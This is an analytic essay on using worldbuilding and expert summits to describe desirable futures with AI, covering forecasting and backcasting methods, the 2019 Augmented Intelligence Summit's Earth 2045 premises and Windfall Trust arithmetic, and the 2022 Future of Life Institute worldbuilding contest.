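# Worldbuilding and expert summits for describing a desirable future with AI

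## What it means to describe a good future with AI

Worldbuilding means inventing a coherent, detailed world, including its institutions, economy, technology and daily life. Novelists and game designers use it to create settings. Since the late 2010s, a few research institutes have used it for planning. They gather AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and others, and ask them to describe a future with advanced AI that they would want. The results range from half a page of notes to worlds with laws, treaties and a timeline of events. The organisers hope these worlds will help people decide what to research, build and legislate now.

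An early example, the Augmented Intelligence Summit, opened on 28 March 2019 at a conference centre in Scotts Valley, California. *AIS Program* (Gronlund, 2019) scheduled an hour of work in groups of five to seven after dinner on the first evening. Each group was to invent a character living in 2045 and imagine one day of that person's life, while a volunteer took notes on butcher paper.

The organisers had asked everyone to read beforehand a short description of the year in question, the Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019). It set out the starting premises, which are the facts about the imagined world that organisers fix before participants begin. In this world, artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many domains about as flexibly as a human. Cars drive themselves, and even very poor people can have an AI assistant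 with a legal duty to act in their interest. Automation has also put a great many people out of work, so a group describing its character's day soon has to decide who pays for basic needs such as breakfast.

### One question, four kinds of answer

The larger question behind the breakfast is who owns the wealth that AI creates in 2045. People can approach it in at least four ways, which they often confuse because all four produce confident-sounding sentences about 2045.

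A forecast is a statement of how likely a future event is. A forecaster would ask a question narrow enough for a referee to settle, such as whether the ten largest AI companies will take more than half of the world's profits from AI in 2045. The answer is a probability, which the forecaster's own wishes should not influence. One outcome cannot show that a forecast of 40 per cent was wrong, but anyone can score a forecaster's record over many questions. Forecasts in actual use tend to cover nearer dates and narrower questions than this example. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites one from the prediction site Metaculus about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The median prediction for the end of 2025 was a score of 1.21.

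An exploratory scenario is an account of how the future could unfold, whether or not anyone wants it. Scenarios of this kind usually come in sets, and a set gives several answers to the ownership question without choosing among them. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote such a set for the Centre in July 2025, with five scenarios called The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Most of them have two endings. Their stories stop around 2030, well short of 2045, but they already point in different directions on wealth:

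- In The Plateau, AI companies run out of good training data and investors lose interest. One ending, A Bright Winter, has free open-source systems keeping prices low, so that much of the benefit goes to users and not to shareholders.
- The other ending of The Plateau, Decentralised Mayhem, has criminals using freely available models for mass hacking. Small businesses must then buy protection from the big AI vendors, whose industry had released the dangerous models in the first place.
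- In Big AI, a few American firms control the chips, the cloud infrastructure and the distribution channels. The ending called Silicon Blackmail takes this to the point where even governments cannot challenge them.

A vision is an account of a future that its authors want and consider possible. Earth 2045, as the summit's organisers called their world, is a qualified example. The Future of Life Institute described it as plausible and aspirational, but said its features were neither predictions nor necessarily goals. It includes several things that probably nobody at the summit wanted, such as mass job displacement and deadly AI-assisted attacks. In this world, AI companies have signed a Windfall Clause, a pledge to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. The money goes to a Windfall Trust, in which every person on Earth holds one share and which pays a basic income, among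 other things. Global output has grown tenfold since 2019, and inequality has fallen substantially.

The trust stands at 20 per cent of global GDP in 2044, but the organisers did not specify whether that figure means its yearly income or its total holdings. If it means holdings, a return of 5 per cent would pay out only about 1 per cent of global GDP a year. That would be a useful supplement for poor people but hardly enough for a displaced worker in a rich country to live on. A vision of the future more often fails because its sums don't work for the people who would live in it than because it scores badly as a forecast.

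Backcasting starts from a chosen future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. For the trust to have its 20 per cent in 2044, the clause must have been paying out for some years. In the organisers' timeline, a large American company crosses the profit threshold for the first time in 2033. The companies must have signed before then, and in the timeline the first does so in 2023 and all the major American and British AI groups have by 2025. Working backwards makes it easier to notice that the signatures come eight years before the money. That order is probably essential, since a company gives up a hypothetical fortune more readily than one it already has. Backcasting identifies what somebody would have to do first, but it does not show that the steps will happen or that they would be enough.

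### How the five scenarios were made

Özcan and colleagues used morphological analysis rather than simply inventing five interesting stories. This method involves listing the factors on which the future depends, giving each a small number of possible values, forming every combination, and discarding the combinations that make no sense. It is appealing because it forces researchers to consider futures that would not have occurred to them.

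The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then cut them to nine, trying to keep those that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash against AI because backlash matters mainly through its effect on other factors, such as an international treaty. It also dropped job loss, which follows largely from how autonomous AI systems are, because another factor partly covers autonomy. It turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. For "Automated AI R&D", the answer is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. For the treaty, the answer is yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models.

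Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Nobody wants to read 512 scenarios, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that could not or need not go together. Striking out one pair removes 128 combinations at a stroke, because the other seven questions can take any value. The team judged, for instance, that Washington and Beijing would not launch an all-out AI race if AI could not speed up its own development, so every combination with the race and without automated research went. They also ruled out, in the absence of a treaty, a developer a full year ahead of all its rivals together with an American lead over China of less than a year. (This assumes that the front-runner would be American.)

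The Centre spells out four exclusions of this kind, which reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The team then narrowed the remaining combinations to about ten storylines, and finally to five scenarios, through discussion, grouping and comments from 20 outside experts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but added a second ending with a long stand-off after reviewers objected. The combinatorial step made the start of the process thorough, but it did not by itself produce the five scenarios, as the Centre acknowledges. The Centre also declined to attach probabilities to the scenarios, because it wanted policymakers to think through each one rather than bet on the most likely.

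One of the four scenarios the team excluded was a fairly attractive future, in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. The team dropped it "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That is a reasonable choice for a document about preparing for trouble, but if every scenario exercise filters this way, attractive futures will be left out unless somebody deliberately describes them.

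### Where the methods came from

By the late 1960s, writers on technological planning distinguished between exploring where present trends lead and starting from a goal, as the Apollo programme had. Backcasting developed from the second approach in debates about energy. In the 1970s, Amory Lovins contrasted two paths that the United States might follow over 50 years. One continued recent trends, with ever more large power stations. The other started from long-term goals and combined efficient energy use, renewable sources and transitional use of fossil fuels. The energy researcher John Robinson drew on this kind of analysis and named it in *Energy backcasting* (1982), where he proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how a country could meet them.

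Eight years later Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass: a recipe for people who hate to predict*, recommended the method for environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years. The long horizon is one reason to use it. Mander et al. (2008), reviewing British energy scenarios, contrasted backcasting with scenarios that extend a few key drivers forward, and noted that a problem like climate change calls for a break with long-term trends. Extending trends is a poor way to find such a break. But the last step of backcasting, working out from the chain of milestones what a ministry should do this year, is often underdeveloped.

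Gaia Dempsey, whose consultancy 7th Future helped to organise the 2019 summit, traced the history of worldbuilding in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018). She started with J.R.R. Tolkien's Middle-earth, moved on to online games, in which millions of people trade and socialise inside an invented economy, and ended with the companies, foundations and communities that had taken up the technique over the previous decade. Her version of it has four stages. A group first assembles what is known about a subject. It then works out how the connected systems would develop up to a chosen year, records the resulting world in a form others can use, and finally runs scenarios inside it.

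Dempsey's example of the second stage was a world in which all schooling happens in virtual reality, which she did not expect to come about. Imagining it raises questions about where the server farms are, how they affect the environment, and who holds power over the system. Her interviewer wondered about detention, and Dempsey pointed out that it is hard to keep pupils after class when they can log out. The method works out what would follow from one invented fact, and some of the consequences turn out to be real problems. As evidence that this helps, Dempsey cited a project with a Native Alaskan tribe that led to a digital fabrication lab on its reservation, in partnership with MIT. This is a practitioner's report of her field's successes, and we can't tell from it what the tribe would have done with an ordinary planning meeting.

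The third idea, existential hope, also draws on Tolkien. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tried to define existential catastrophe and found that the obvious definitions handled partial losses poorly. For example, if a totalitarian regime took over the world and left only a slight chance of escape, something terrible would have happened, even though humanity would not be extinct and its potential would not be entirely lost. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about and "expected" means weighted by probability.

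Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is one in ten. When the regime takes over, expected value falls from 100 to 10, which is a catastrophe. If the last hope of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 10 to 0, which is a second catastrophe. But if humanity escapes, expected value rises from 10 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord needed a word for this kind of rise, so they borrowed "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's term for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance that something this good happens to humanity's future. They suggest the origin of life as an existential eucatastrophe that has probably already occurred.

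The term spread further than the mathematics. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, built a programme around it, and *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) presents short visions from one of the institute's workshops. One, "Good Singularity", describes a future with a basic income, protected wildlife and a "true truth system" that makes society transparent. Its signs of progress after ten years include fewer wars, windfall trusts and better approval ratings for Congress. The vision is appealing but hard to examine. Worldbuilding is supposed to make people answer questions such as who runs the truth system and what happens to a person who disputes its findings, but a half-page sketch can omit them.

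### Why the organisers wanted a destination

The organizers of the 2019 summit gave two main reasons for the effort, apart from their belief that a hopeful picture motivates people better than a frightening one. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gave the first in the summit's reading material, which said that media portrayals of the future, especially Hollywood's, are "almost always dystopic". In the 2018 podcast, he said that students who come to him for career advice begin with what they hope to do, not with the possibility of being murdered, whereas humanity as a species watches films like *Terminator* or *Blade Runner*.

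Two film titles are too few to support a general claim, and Tegmark offered no count, so his claim is best taken as an impression. There are counterexamples. Benevolent machine minds run the prosperous civilisation of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and the android Data is among the most decent officers in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. These examples refute "always" but are little evidence against "almost always". Testing the claim would require a sample of films chosen without regard to their mood and a rule for sorting them. That rule would be hard to write, since nearly every plot needs something to go wrong. *Blade Runner* takes place in a wretched city, but many viewers end up on the side of its artificial humans. In the same podcast as Tegmark, Dempsey took one of her favourite examples of good technology from *Ready Player One*, a dystopian novel in which the virtual-reality system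 makes the hero exercise before he can log in. It is plausible that films about AI lean dark, but the organisers did not establish how far they lean or whether audiences come away with less idea of a good outcome.

The second reason, which does not depend on the cinema, is that people need a goal beyond avoiding disaster. Anthony Aguirre, another physicist and co-founder of the Institute, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that it is important not to fall into the pit, but that one should also have a destination, "the resort at the other end of the jungle". This seems logically right. Humanity survives in both Silicon Blackmail and Earth 2045, so someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction has no grounds to prefer one to the other. Most of the argument about who should own AI's wealth concerns differences between futures in which humanity survives.

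An early commenter on *Existential risk and existential hope*, on the forum LessWrong, objected that the creation of powerful AI is the moment that matters most, and that it is better for people to cooperate then on an acceptable outcome than to "quibble and all try to create personal eucatastrophes". Nearly everyone can agree on avoiding disaster, but not on ideals. The reply was that, although much depends on whether there is a long future at all, attention to risks alone may favour measures against each risk in turn, when it could be wiser to aim for a good intermediate state from which people can handle whatever comes. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it, because the intermediate state also has to be described, and people may disagree about that too.

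Aguirre thought they should start discussing the subject itself. He complained of people, himself included, who only "talk about talking about what we should and shouldn't do". Three months later his institute, the Future of Life Institute, attempted that discussion and presented it as an experiment. Its announcement, *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, asked whether a mixed group could develop a collective, concrete and realistic vision of a positive AI future, and hypothesized that it could.

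## How the 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit built an imagined world

The experiment ran from a Thursday evening to Sunday lunchtime. The Future of Life Institute organised it with Gaia Dempsey's consultancy 7th Future, the Foresight Institute, and the Partnership on AI, through which large technology companies work with universities and civil-society groups on making AI benefit people. According to a Future of Life Institute newsletter, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, the Institute's director of media and outreach, prepared by taking a training session in worldbuilding. They then led the main building session at the summit, probably with only a few months' more experience of worldbuilding than the participants.

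### Dempsey's four stages

The first of Dempsey's four stages is to gather what is known about a subject. The builders then draw seed information from it, a handful of facts they will treat as true of the future world. Dempsey said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the outcome depends on the quality of these inputs. Her team tried to make them believable without constraining participants so much that they had nothing left to invent.

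In the second stage, the builders work out how the connected systems develop, reasoning both forward and backward. In Dempsey's example of virtual schooling, they can ask what would follow from it and what must already have happened to make it possible, such as an advance that makes computing far more efficient. Dempsey used the word "predict" for this work, but the prediction is conditional, so a person can reason well about what universal virtual schooling would require while doubting that it will ever exist.

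The third stage is recording the world. Dempsey had in mind linked databases and especially pictures, which make abstract ideas feel more concrete. In the fourth stage, people can use the finished world to run scenarios, and also to develop a policy, a product or a course.

The summit's organisers did most of the first stage themselves and sent participants the result as reading. Participants were to do the second stage on Friday and the fourth over the rest of the weekend. Little in the programme corresponded to the third stage apart from notes on butcher paper and a shared timeline.

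### Who runs Earth 2045

The most important premise of the eight-page reading is that artificial general intelligence takes the form of "comprehensive AI services". In Earth 2045, as the Future of Life Institute described it, people have built these services and avoided creating individual AI agents far beyond human intellect. The services are large collections of modules, each a tool that other modules or the people in charge can call on. One module might check contracts and another might design reactor parts. Together the modules are more intelligent than anything that existed in 2019, including human society as a whole, but they are supposed to serve human goals and have none of their own. The organisers preferred this arrangement partly because a single opaque intelligence might develop drives that conflict with human wellbeing.

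The most capable of these systems keep order in three spheres of influence, one American, one European and one Chinese. Humans control these systems, although the systems can issue executive directives. They work somewhat like mutual defence treaties among many nations. They have a monopoly on nuclear weapons and other large-scale force, and have negotiated verifiable agreements with one another. They stop anyone from developing a rival superintelligence and enforce the law on less capable AI.

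This is a lot to assume in one paragraph of a briefing paper. The organisers did not explain how the human controllers get their positions or how anyone could remove them. A group that placed its character in Lagos or Delhi would also have had to decide whose sphere that person lives in.

Most of the other premises concern ordinary life, and many of them are laws. In the EU, the United States and many other places, people own the data they generate. Parents own a child's data until the child turns 16, and from 16 to 18 parent and child must both agree on its use. No website may require people to give up these rights as a condition of use. Anyone offering an AI that changes people's behaviour in a grossly harmful way, for example by being addictive, must disclose this upfront, much as cigarette packets carry warnings. Machines may not deceptively impersonate humans by voice, text or video.

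The personal AI assistants have duties similar to a lawyer's. If the owner asks for help with an obvious crime, the assistant refuses and tries to talk the owner out of it, but it doesn't report the owner. People generally believe that AI systems are not conscious, and they frown on systems that seem to have feelings. The major companies explicitly aim to build systems that are not conscious. Most of the world has stopped emitting carbon by 2035, thanks to better monitoring, international rules and AI-assisted advances in materials and nuclear reactors.

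The organisers then listed what had gone wrong in this world. Besides the lost jobs and the deadly attacks, they included the American and European blocs' view of China as a full surveillance state, and species loss and pressure on resources that were extreme, though not catastrophic. The list made the world easier to believe in and gave the participants problems to solve.

### Definitions that carry premises

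A lexicon of 14 entries follows. The organisers admitted that not everyone would agree with the definitions, but proposed them to keep participants from spending the weekend on semantic debates or talking past one another. That was sensible for a meeting of people from so many fields, who could easily have spent an hour on the meaning of "general intelligence" alone.

Some of the definitions also contained assumptions about the technology. To count as AGI at the summit, a system had to be able to pass a challenging Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation, learn a new computer game at least as fast as a person, do well in standardised exams, and explain how it reached its results about as well as a human could. Anyone who accepted the lexicon therefore also accepted that the general AI of 2045 would be fairly transparent, which researchers in 2019 did not know how to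 achieve.

In the lexicon, "existential threat" covers events that could kill 90 per cent or more of life on Earth, and collapses in which all of society loses food, power and clean water for longer than humans can survive. This leaves out Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scenario of a totalitarian world regime, which could still supply all three. The omission matters because three AI systems hold all the heavy weapons in the imagined world. The lexicon had no term for permanent tyranny, though participants worried about it could still raise it.

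The organisers defined existential hope as the idea of achieving a future society that meets every need and removes unnecessary suffering, an ideal "so grand it can encompass everyone's ideal". Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used the term to mean only the chance of something extremely good, which does not require everyone to want the same thing. The summit had set out to discover whether a mixed group can share an ideal, so it was odd for the glossary definition to assume that it can.

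### A history without disasters

The paper ends with a timeline from 2021 to 2044, which the organisers called "extremely incomplete" and asked participants to discuss, argue about and fill in. Every year up to 2035 has at least one entry. The imagined world becomes strange after that, and five of the nine remaining years are blank.

In 2035, for instance, the NATO countries expand their treaty to cover high-level AI systems. In 2041 the American, European and Chinese AI authorities announce a three-way treaty, which the organisers described as AI-mediated. The political order of Earth 2045 appears to rest on this agreement. Between 2035 and 2041 the organisers included only a contract between the US government and Google for a national AI centre, in 2037, and a figure for the size of the Windfall Trust, in 2039. They left the participants to invent how the three powers came to trust one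 another.

The timeline also contains no disasters. Its entries are laws, standards, treaties, technical achievements and economic milestones. The attacks that killed people, the mass layoffs and the loss of species appear in the description of the world but have no dates. Including them in the timeline would have been useful because governments often legislate after disasters. For example, the EU requires AI systems to identify themselves from 2026, and a group could reasonably ask whether something in 2025 prompted that requirement.

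### What the organisers gained by deciding so much

The strongest practical reason for fixing the premises is that many groups were going to work at once. If the organisers had left just three yes-or-no questions open (whether AGI exists, whether people control it, and whether the great powers are at peace), the groups could have designed for eight different worlds. A school system from one world would not fit with a hospital system from another, so nobody could have combined the results on Friday afternoon.

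The Future of Life Institute also gave a psychological reason, claiming that people who mentally commit to one specific future become more creative and better at noticing which variables matter. This is plausible, since a concrete case usually gives people more to reason about than an abstract one, but the announcement included no evidence for it.

The drawback was that some views did not fit easily into the building sessions. A participant might have thought that nobody should build AGI, that humans could not keep control of such systems, or that AI systems would be conscious and deserve rights. Each of these views contradicts a premise or is at least hard to reconcile with one. Participants could criticize Earth 2045 in a later session, in which red teams looked for its weaknesses, but by then they had spent three sessions filling in its details.

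Fixed premises also weakened the experiment. The Institute's hypothesis was that a mixed group could develop a collective vision of a positive future with AI. But before the participants arrived, the organisers had already decided who would control the weapons, who would share in the profits and what the main laws would be. A rich and coherent Earth 2045 by Sunday would have shown that such a group can extend a vision it is given. The design did not test whether the group could agree on a vision in the first place, which is much harder.

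The Institute had also asked whether the work could be done inclusively. Attendance was by application, and tuition was $495. The Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit Speakers* lists people from fields including cosmology, computer science, welfare economics, genomics, philosophy of science and developmental psychology. All of them worked at American or British institutions. China runs one of the three spheres in Earth 2045, and the organisers described that sphere largely by what the other two suspected of it. There is no public list of participants, so the audience may have been more varied than the speakers.

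### From one person's day to fifteen systems

The exercises moved from small to large. On Thursday, participants imagined a day in one character's life, which let them get to know the world and each other and forced them to be specific.

On Friday morning, after two talks, Aguirre introduced worldbuilding as a "Mechanical Turk" modelling process. The original Mechanical Turk was an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, and Amazon later used the name for an online market where people do small tasks for computers. Gronlund printed only the talk's title, but the idea seems to be that no computer can simulate a whole society in 2045, so groups of people act as the parts of the model and pass their results to one another.

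The participants then worked for an hour and a half in about 15 groups of five to seven, which implies that roughly 75 to 105 people attended. Each group took one system or theme, such as healthcare, education, manufacturing, democratic processes, economic justice or neuroethics. Conn's exercise had four prompts: "If This, Then What, So What, How did we get there". The programme did not explain them further.

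Suppose a group is working on criminal justice, and its "if this" is the rule that a personal AI assistant will refuse to help with a crime but won't report its owner. The police will then want the assistant's records, and the courts will need a rule about when the police can see them. The organisers compared the assistant to a lawyer, so an obvious choice is a rule like lawyer-client confidentiality.

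A client talks to a lawyer now and then, but an assistant may be present all day, so the same confidentiality rule would shield far more of a person's life. In many American states, a lawyer may break confidence to prevent a death. The group would have to decide whether an assistant may call for help when its owner describes a plan to kill someone. The assistants vary in power, so a rich suspect might get much better advice than a poor one.

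The last prompt, "how did we get there", is a small backcasting exercise. In the organisers' timeline, a large company introduces the fiduciary assistant as a marketing concept in 2029. Industry groups develop the standards in 2031, and the EU and the United States adopt them in 2032. This means the companies that sell the assistants have drafted the rules on what the assistants keep secret. A group that disliked this could add a court case or a public inquiry in 2030, and would then have identified something that people might want to start on earlier.

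### What the trust would pay

The organisers said that the economy had grown by about 10 per cent a year on average and that global GDP had risen tenfold since 2019. A group working on economic justice would have needed to do some arithmetic with these figures before it could answer "then what". Over the 26 years from 2019 to 2045, growth of exactly 10 per cent a year would multiply GDP by about 11.9, while a tenfold rise needs only about 9.3 per cent a year. The two figures agree well enough, since the growth rate was only "about" 10 per cent.

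This growth is extraordinary, since at the world's usual rate of roughly 3 per cent a year, output would only slightly more than double over the same period. The organisers added that by some measures growth reached 20 per cent in the early 2040s. Four years at that rate would double output, so growth could average about 7.4 per cent in the other 22 years and still reach the imagined total.

The Windfall Trust is harder to interpret, because "20% of global GDP" could describe either its annual income or the size of its fund. To estimate what each would mean for one person, this section assumes that world output was $88 trillion in 2019 and that 9.4 billion people will be alive in 2045. These round figures do not come from the briefing paper. Tenfold growth gives an output of $880 trillion at 2019 prices, or about $94,000 per person. A fifth of the total is $176 trillion. If that is the size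 of the fund, the estimate also assumes that the fund pays out 4% of its value each year.

| | 20% is the trust's yearly income | 20% is the trust's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out each year | $176 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Share of world output | 20% | 0.8% |
| Per person, per year | about $18,700 | about $750 |
| Per person, per day | about $51 | about $2 |

The answers differ by a factor of 25 whatever one assumes about output and population, because 4 per cent is one twenty-fifth of the whole. A family of four would receive about $75,000 a year in one case and $3,000 in the other. With the larger sum, a lorry driver who has lost his job to a machine could stay at home and still pay for food, but with the smaller he would need other work or help from his government. Both figures are upper limits, since the trust provides other things besides a basic income.

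The two readings also imply very different contributions from the companies. If the 20 per cent is yearly income, most of it presumably comes from companies that have signed the Windfall Clause. They would be giving away a fifth of everything the world produces, a larger share than the US federal government collects in taxes from the American economy. Their total profits would have to be even larger, because the clause applies only to profits above a very high threshold.

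A fund is easier to fill. According to the timeline, the trust grows from 5 per cent of global GDP in 2039 to 20 per cent in 2044. If its investments grow at the same rate as the economy, their value relative to GDP stays constant until somebody adds money. A rise of 15 percentage points in five years therefore needs new contributions averaging 3 per cent of global GDP a year, plus whatever the trust pays out. This is still an enormous sum, but much less than a fifth of global GDP.

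An earlier entry also suggests that the percentage describes the fund's total value rather than a single year's donations. The first company crosses the profit threshold in 2033, and a year later the trust is already at 1 per cent of GDP. With steady growth, that would be about $3.3 trillion, more than three times Google's record 2030 revenue in the timeline. It is very hard to believe that companies donated this much in a single year so soon after the first payment, but a little easier to believe that the fund had reached this value, since governments and philanthropists had been helping to build it up since 2025.

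The premise that global inequality has fallen substantially fits better with the larger payments. Two dollars a day would matter a lot to the world's poorest people, but it would do little to narrow the gap between a displaced worker and the owner of an AI company. The organisers said that other mechanisms also spread the wealth, and their timeline includes a massive redistribution programme in China. A group on economic justice could have kept the modest trust and relied on such programmes, or kept the generous trust and explained where the money came from. Either would have contributed to Earth 2045 and taken about ten minutes of arithmetic.

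### Putting the pieces together

After lunch on Friday, all the groups met for an hour-long synthesis session. A facilitator was to help them combine their insights and find where they agreed and conflicted. The session was supposed to produce a richer description of Earth 2045 with a single timeline of events. If all 15 groups reported, each had about four minutes, with no time left for argument.

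The organisers' premises contain at least one conflict that such a session should catch. Medicine in Earth 2045 depends on machine learning applied to massive datasets, but all adults control their own data, and companies may not demand it as a condition of using their services. A healthcare group would probably assume that the data is available, while a group on economic justice might assume that people sell it and live partly on the proceeds. Together, the two accounts imply either a very large bill for hospitals or a law that treats medical data differently from other data, which neither group could easily have noticed alone.

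Participants next tested the world, with the red teams on Friday afternoon and a role-playing session on Saturday morning. On Saturday afternoon they turned back to the present. Marc Fleurbaey, a welfare economist at Princeton, was to speak on theories of justice and on solutions that might become practical in an economy with advanced AI. In a hackathon-style session after that, people had one minute each to pitch an idea for moving the real world towards Earth 2045. They formed groups around the ideas, worked on them for an hour and a half, and presented them on Sunday morning. The last half-hour was for next steps.

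Gronlund asked the groups to choose a system or an opportunity they had come across while building the world or playing a role in it. This tied their proposals to the imagined world. Otherwise, people could have pitched projects they already had in mind when they arrived. Somebody who had spent Friday on AI assistants and criminal justice, for example, might propose drafting a model confidentiality rule, which a law school could begin in 2019, before the assistants existed.

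The programme gave only three and a half hours to building the world, across the imagined day, the system groups and the synthesis session, compared with about five hours of talks. Some talks may have helped participants with the worldbuilding, but one that would have helped directly was not in the final programme. In one version of its announcement, which still called the imagined world Planet 7, the Future of Life Institute promised a talk by David Haussler, a genomics researcher, on what a plausible and attractive healthcare system could look like by 2045. In the final programme, he was listed to speak about genomics and the evolution of the mind instead.

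### Only the design is public

The Institute published the briefing paper and the programme, but there appears to be no public version of the participants' enriched description of Earth 2045, their unified timeline or their proposals from Sunday morning.

Later mentions of the summit are brief. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Six Month Report* (2019) confirms that it took place, and that Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, sat on the steering committee, gave a keynote and ran a scenario simulation. The EA Newsletter (2019), a bulletin of the effective altruism movement, mentioned the summit in half a sentence. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast at the end of 2019, staff member Tucker Davey praised the participants' motivation and range of disciplines but did not mention anything they had produced.

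The summit met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. The Institute could therefore have published a finished timeline without naming anyone. It may have put off the write-up because it had too few people to do it. On the same podcast, Aguirre recalled that a different conference, in January 2019, had produced a long list of good projects, some of which had stalled because there were not enough people to do them.

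Another Institute meeting that year, on lethal autonomous weapons, produced a more tangible result. Max Tegmark and his colleagues invited experts who had argued publicly for and against such weapons to his house, and asked them to write down anything they all agreed should be done to reduce the dangers. The group published its recommendations in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Everyone there could see that the meeting would have failed if they had agreed on nothing. The organisers of the Augmented Intelligence Summit never stated publicly what result would have counted against their hypothesis, and outsiders can't judge whether it held without the participants' work.

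## The 2022 contest for hopeful worlds with general AI

The Future of Life Institute's next worldbuilding exercise left a much fuller public record. It was a contest, open from 1 January to 15 April 2022, in which anyone could submit a complete imagined world. The Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* reports that 144 teams took part, with 352 members from 44 countries. The Institute published the 20 finalists' worlds online. The 2019 summit was much smaller; Aguirre later remembered 40 or 50 people there, roughly half the number its programme allowed for.

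Contest entries could also contradict each other. One team could give the whole planet a single AI system, another could imagine a thousand independent artificial people, and both could win prizes. The summit's groups were all filling in one world, so somebody had to settle any contradiction between, for example, the healthcare group and the economic justice group. The contest probably gave its organisers a wider range of ideas than a weekend of negotiation would have, but they learned much less about whether the people behind those ideas could live in each other's worlds. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that agreeing on a desirable future is a huge challenge, and that the Institute was not pushing for any particular one.

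### The rules and the entry form

Every world had to satisfy seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing quickly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising fast as major players.
- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, though challenges remain.
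- The world is not dystopian, and its future looks bright.

Aguirre called these rules "kind of similar" to the summit's. Both exercises were set in 2045, assumed AGI, and divided most of the power among America, Europe and China. But the summit's organisers also decided what form AGI took, who held the heavy weapons and where the profits went, while the contest left those choices to the entrants.

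Aguirre explained that the organisers kept geopolitics close to the present so that AI would be the only major change. He admitted that there was some tension between a technology that can replace most human labour and a world that still looks familiar. He said that resolving this tension was part of the entrants' job.

Teams had to submit a timeline with two events and one data point for each year from 2022 to 2045, 72 items in all. The judges would mark down an incomplete timeline and disqualify one that covered fewer than ten years. Each team also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in someone's life in 2045, and made a picture, video, piece of music or other non-text work.

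The rest of the entry was a questionnaire, with a limit of 250 words for nearly every answer. The Future of Life Institute asked how people had kept AGI safe, whether one system was far more powerful than the others, and how the world had avoided an AI arms race. It asked whether wealth was more or less equally distributed than in 2022, and how long the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent could expect to live. It also asked which human rights the United States respected better than in 2022 and which it respected worse, which made it awkward for entrants to imagine only improvements.

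The main prizes were one of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, or $60,000 in total. The judges could add up to five more of $2,000, raising the total to $70,000. To encourage teamwork, the organisers paid larger teams more, with double the prize for a team of five. If every winner had been a team of five, the prizes would have totalled $140,000, which is probably where *IEEE Spectrum* got the "up to $140,000" in its article *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022).

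The judges took about a month to choose the finalists. According to Namgyal and Hanschke, two doctoral students on a prize-winning team, the public then had another month to comment on whether a world inspired them and whether they would want to live there. The judges considered these comments when they ranked the finalists in June.

### Peace Through Prophecy

The Institute announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, where critics attacked its ground rules. Jackson Wagner, an aerospace engineer, wrote several long comments defending the rules, then realised he could have spent the time on an entry. He recruited Holly Oatley, a friend who teaches history and writes fiction, and the artist Diana Gurvich. Their world, "Peace Through Prophecy", won one of the two second prizes.

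Their premise was that humanity is in no condition to manage powerful AI. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, pointed to fractious politics, nearly lawless competition between states and the poorly handled response to the pandemic. So in this world people first improve their institutions, then use them to deal with AI.

The prophecy in the title comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Wagner explained them in *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the winning entries. If a share that pays $1 when a certain candidate wins an election costs 40 cents, the price implies that the candidate has about a 40 per cent chance. A trader who believes the chance is 60 per cent expects to make 20 cents on each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. People without a strong opinion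 tend to stay out, while somebody who has built a detailed model may bet heavily.

The American government in this world uses such markets to choose policies. Citizens vote on what they want society to achieve, and traders bet on which laws would achieve it. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a system like this, which he called futarchy. In his design, if voters wanted less child poverty, traders in one market would bet on what the poverty rate would be in five years if a new benefit passed, and traders in a second market would bet on the rate if it did not. The government would pass the benefit if the first market's estimate was lower, and traders in the second market would get their money back.

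Guillaume Riesen, who hosted the podcast, asked why a crowd would be right about economic policy. A crowd's own actions decide an election, but they don't determine the effect of a tax. Wagner answered that money draws in people with knowledge and strong beliefs. That is a fair answer for questions that resolve within a few years, but a much weaker one for the most important question in this world, whether a plan for controlling AI will work. A trader who bet on catastrophe couldn't collect if it happened, so the market price would probably understate the danger.

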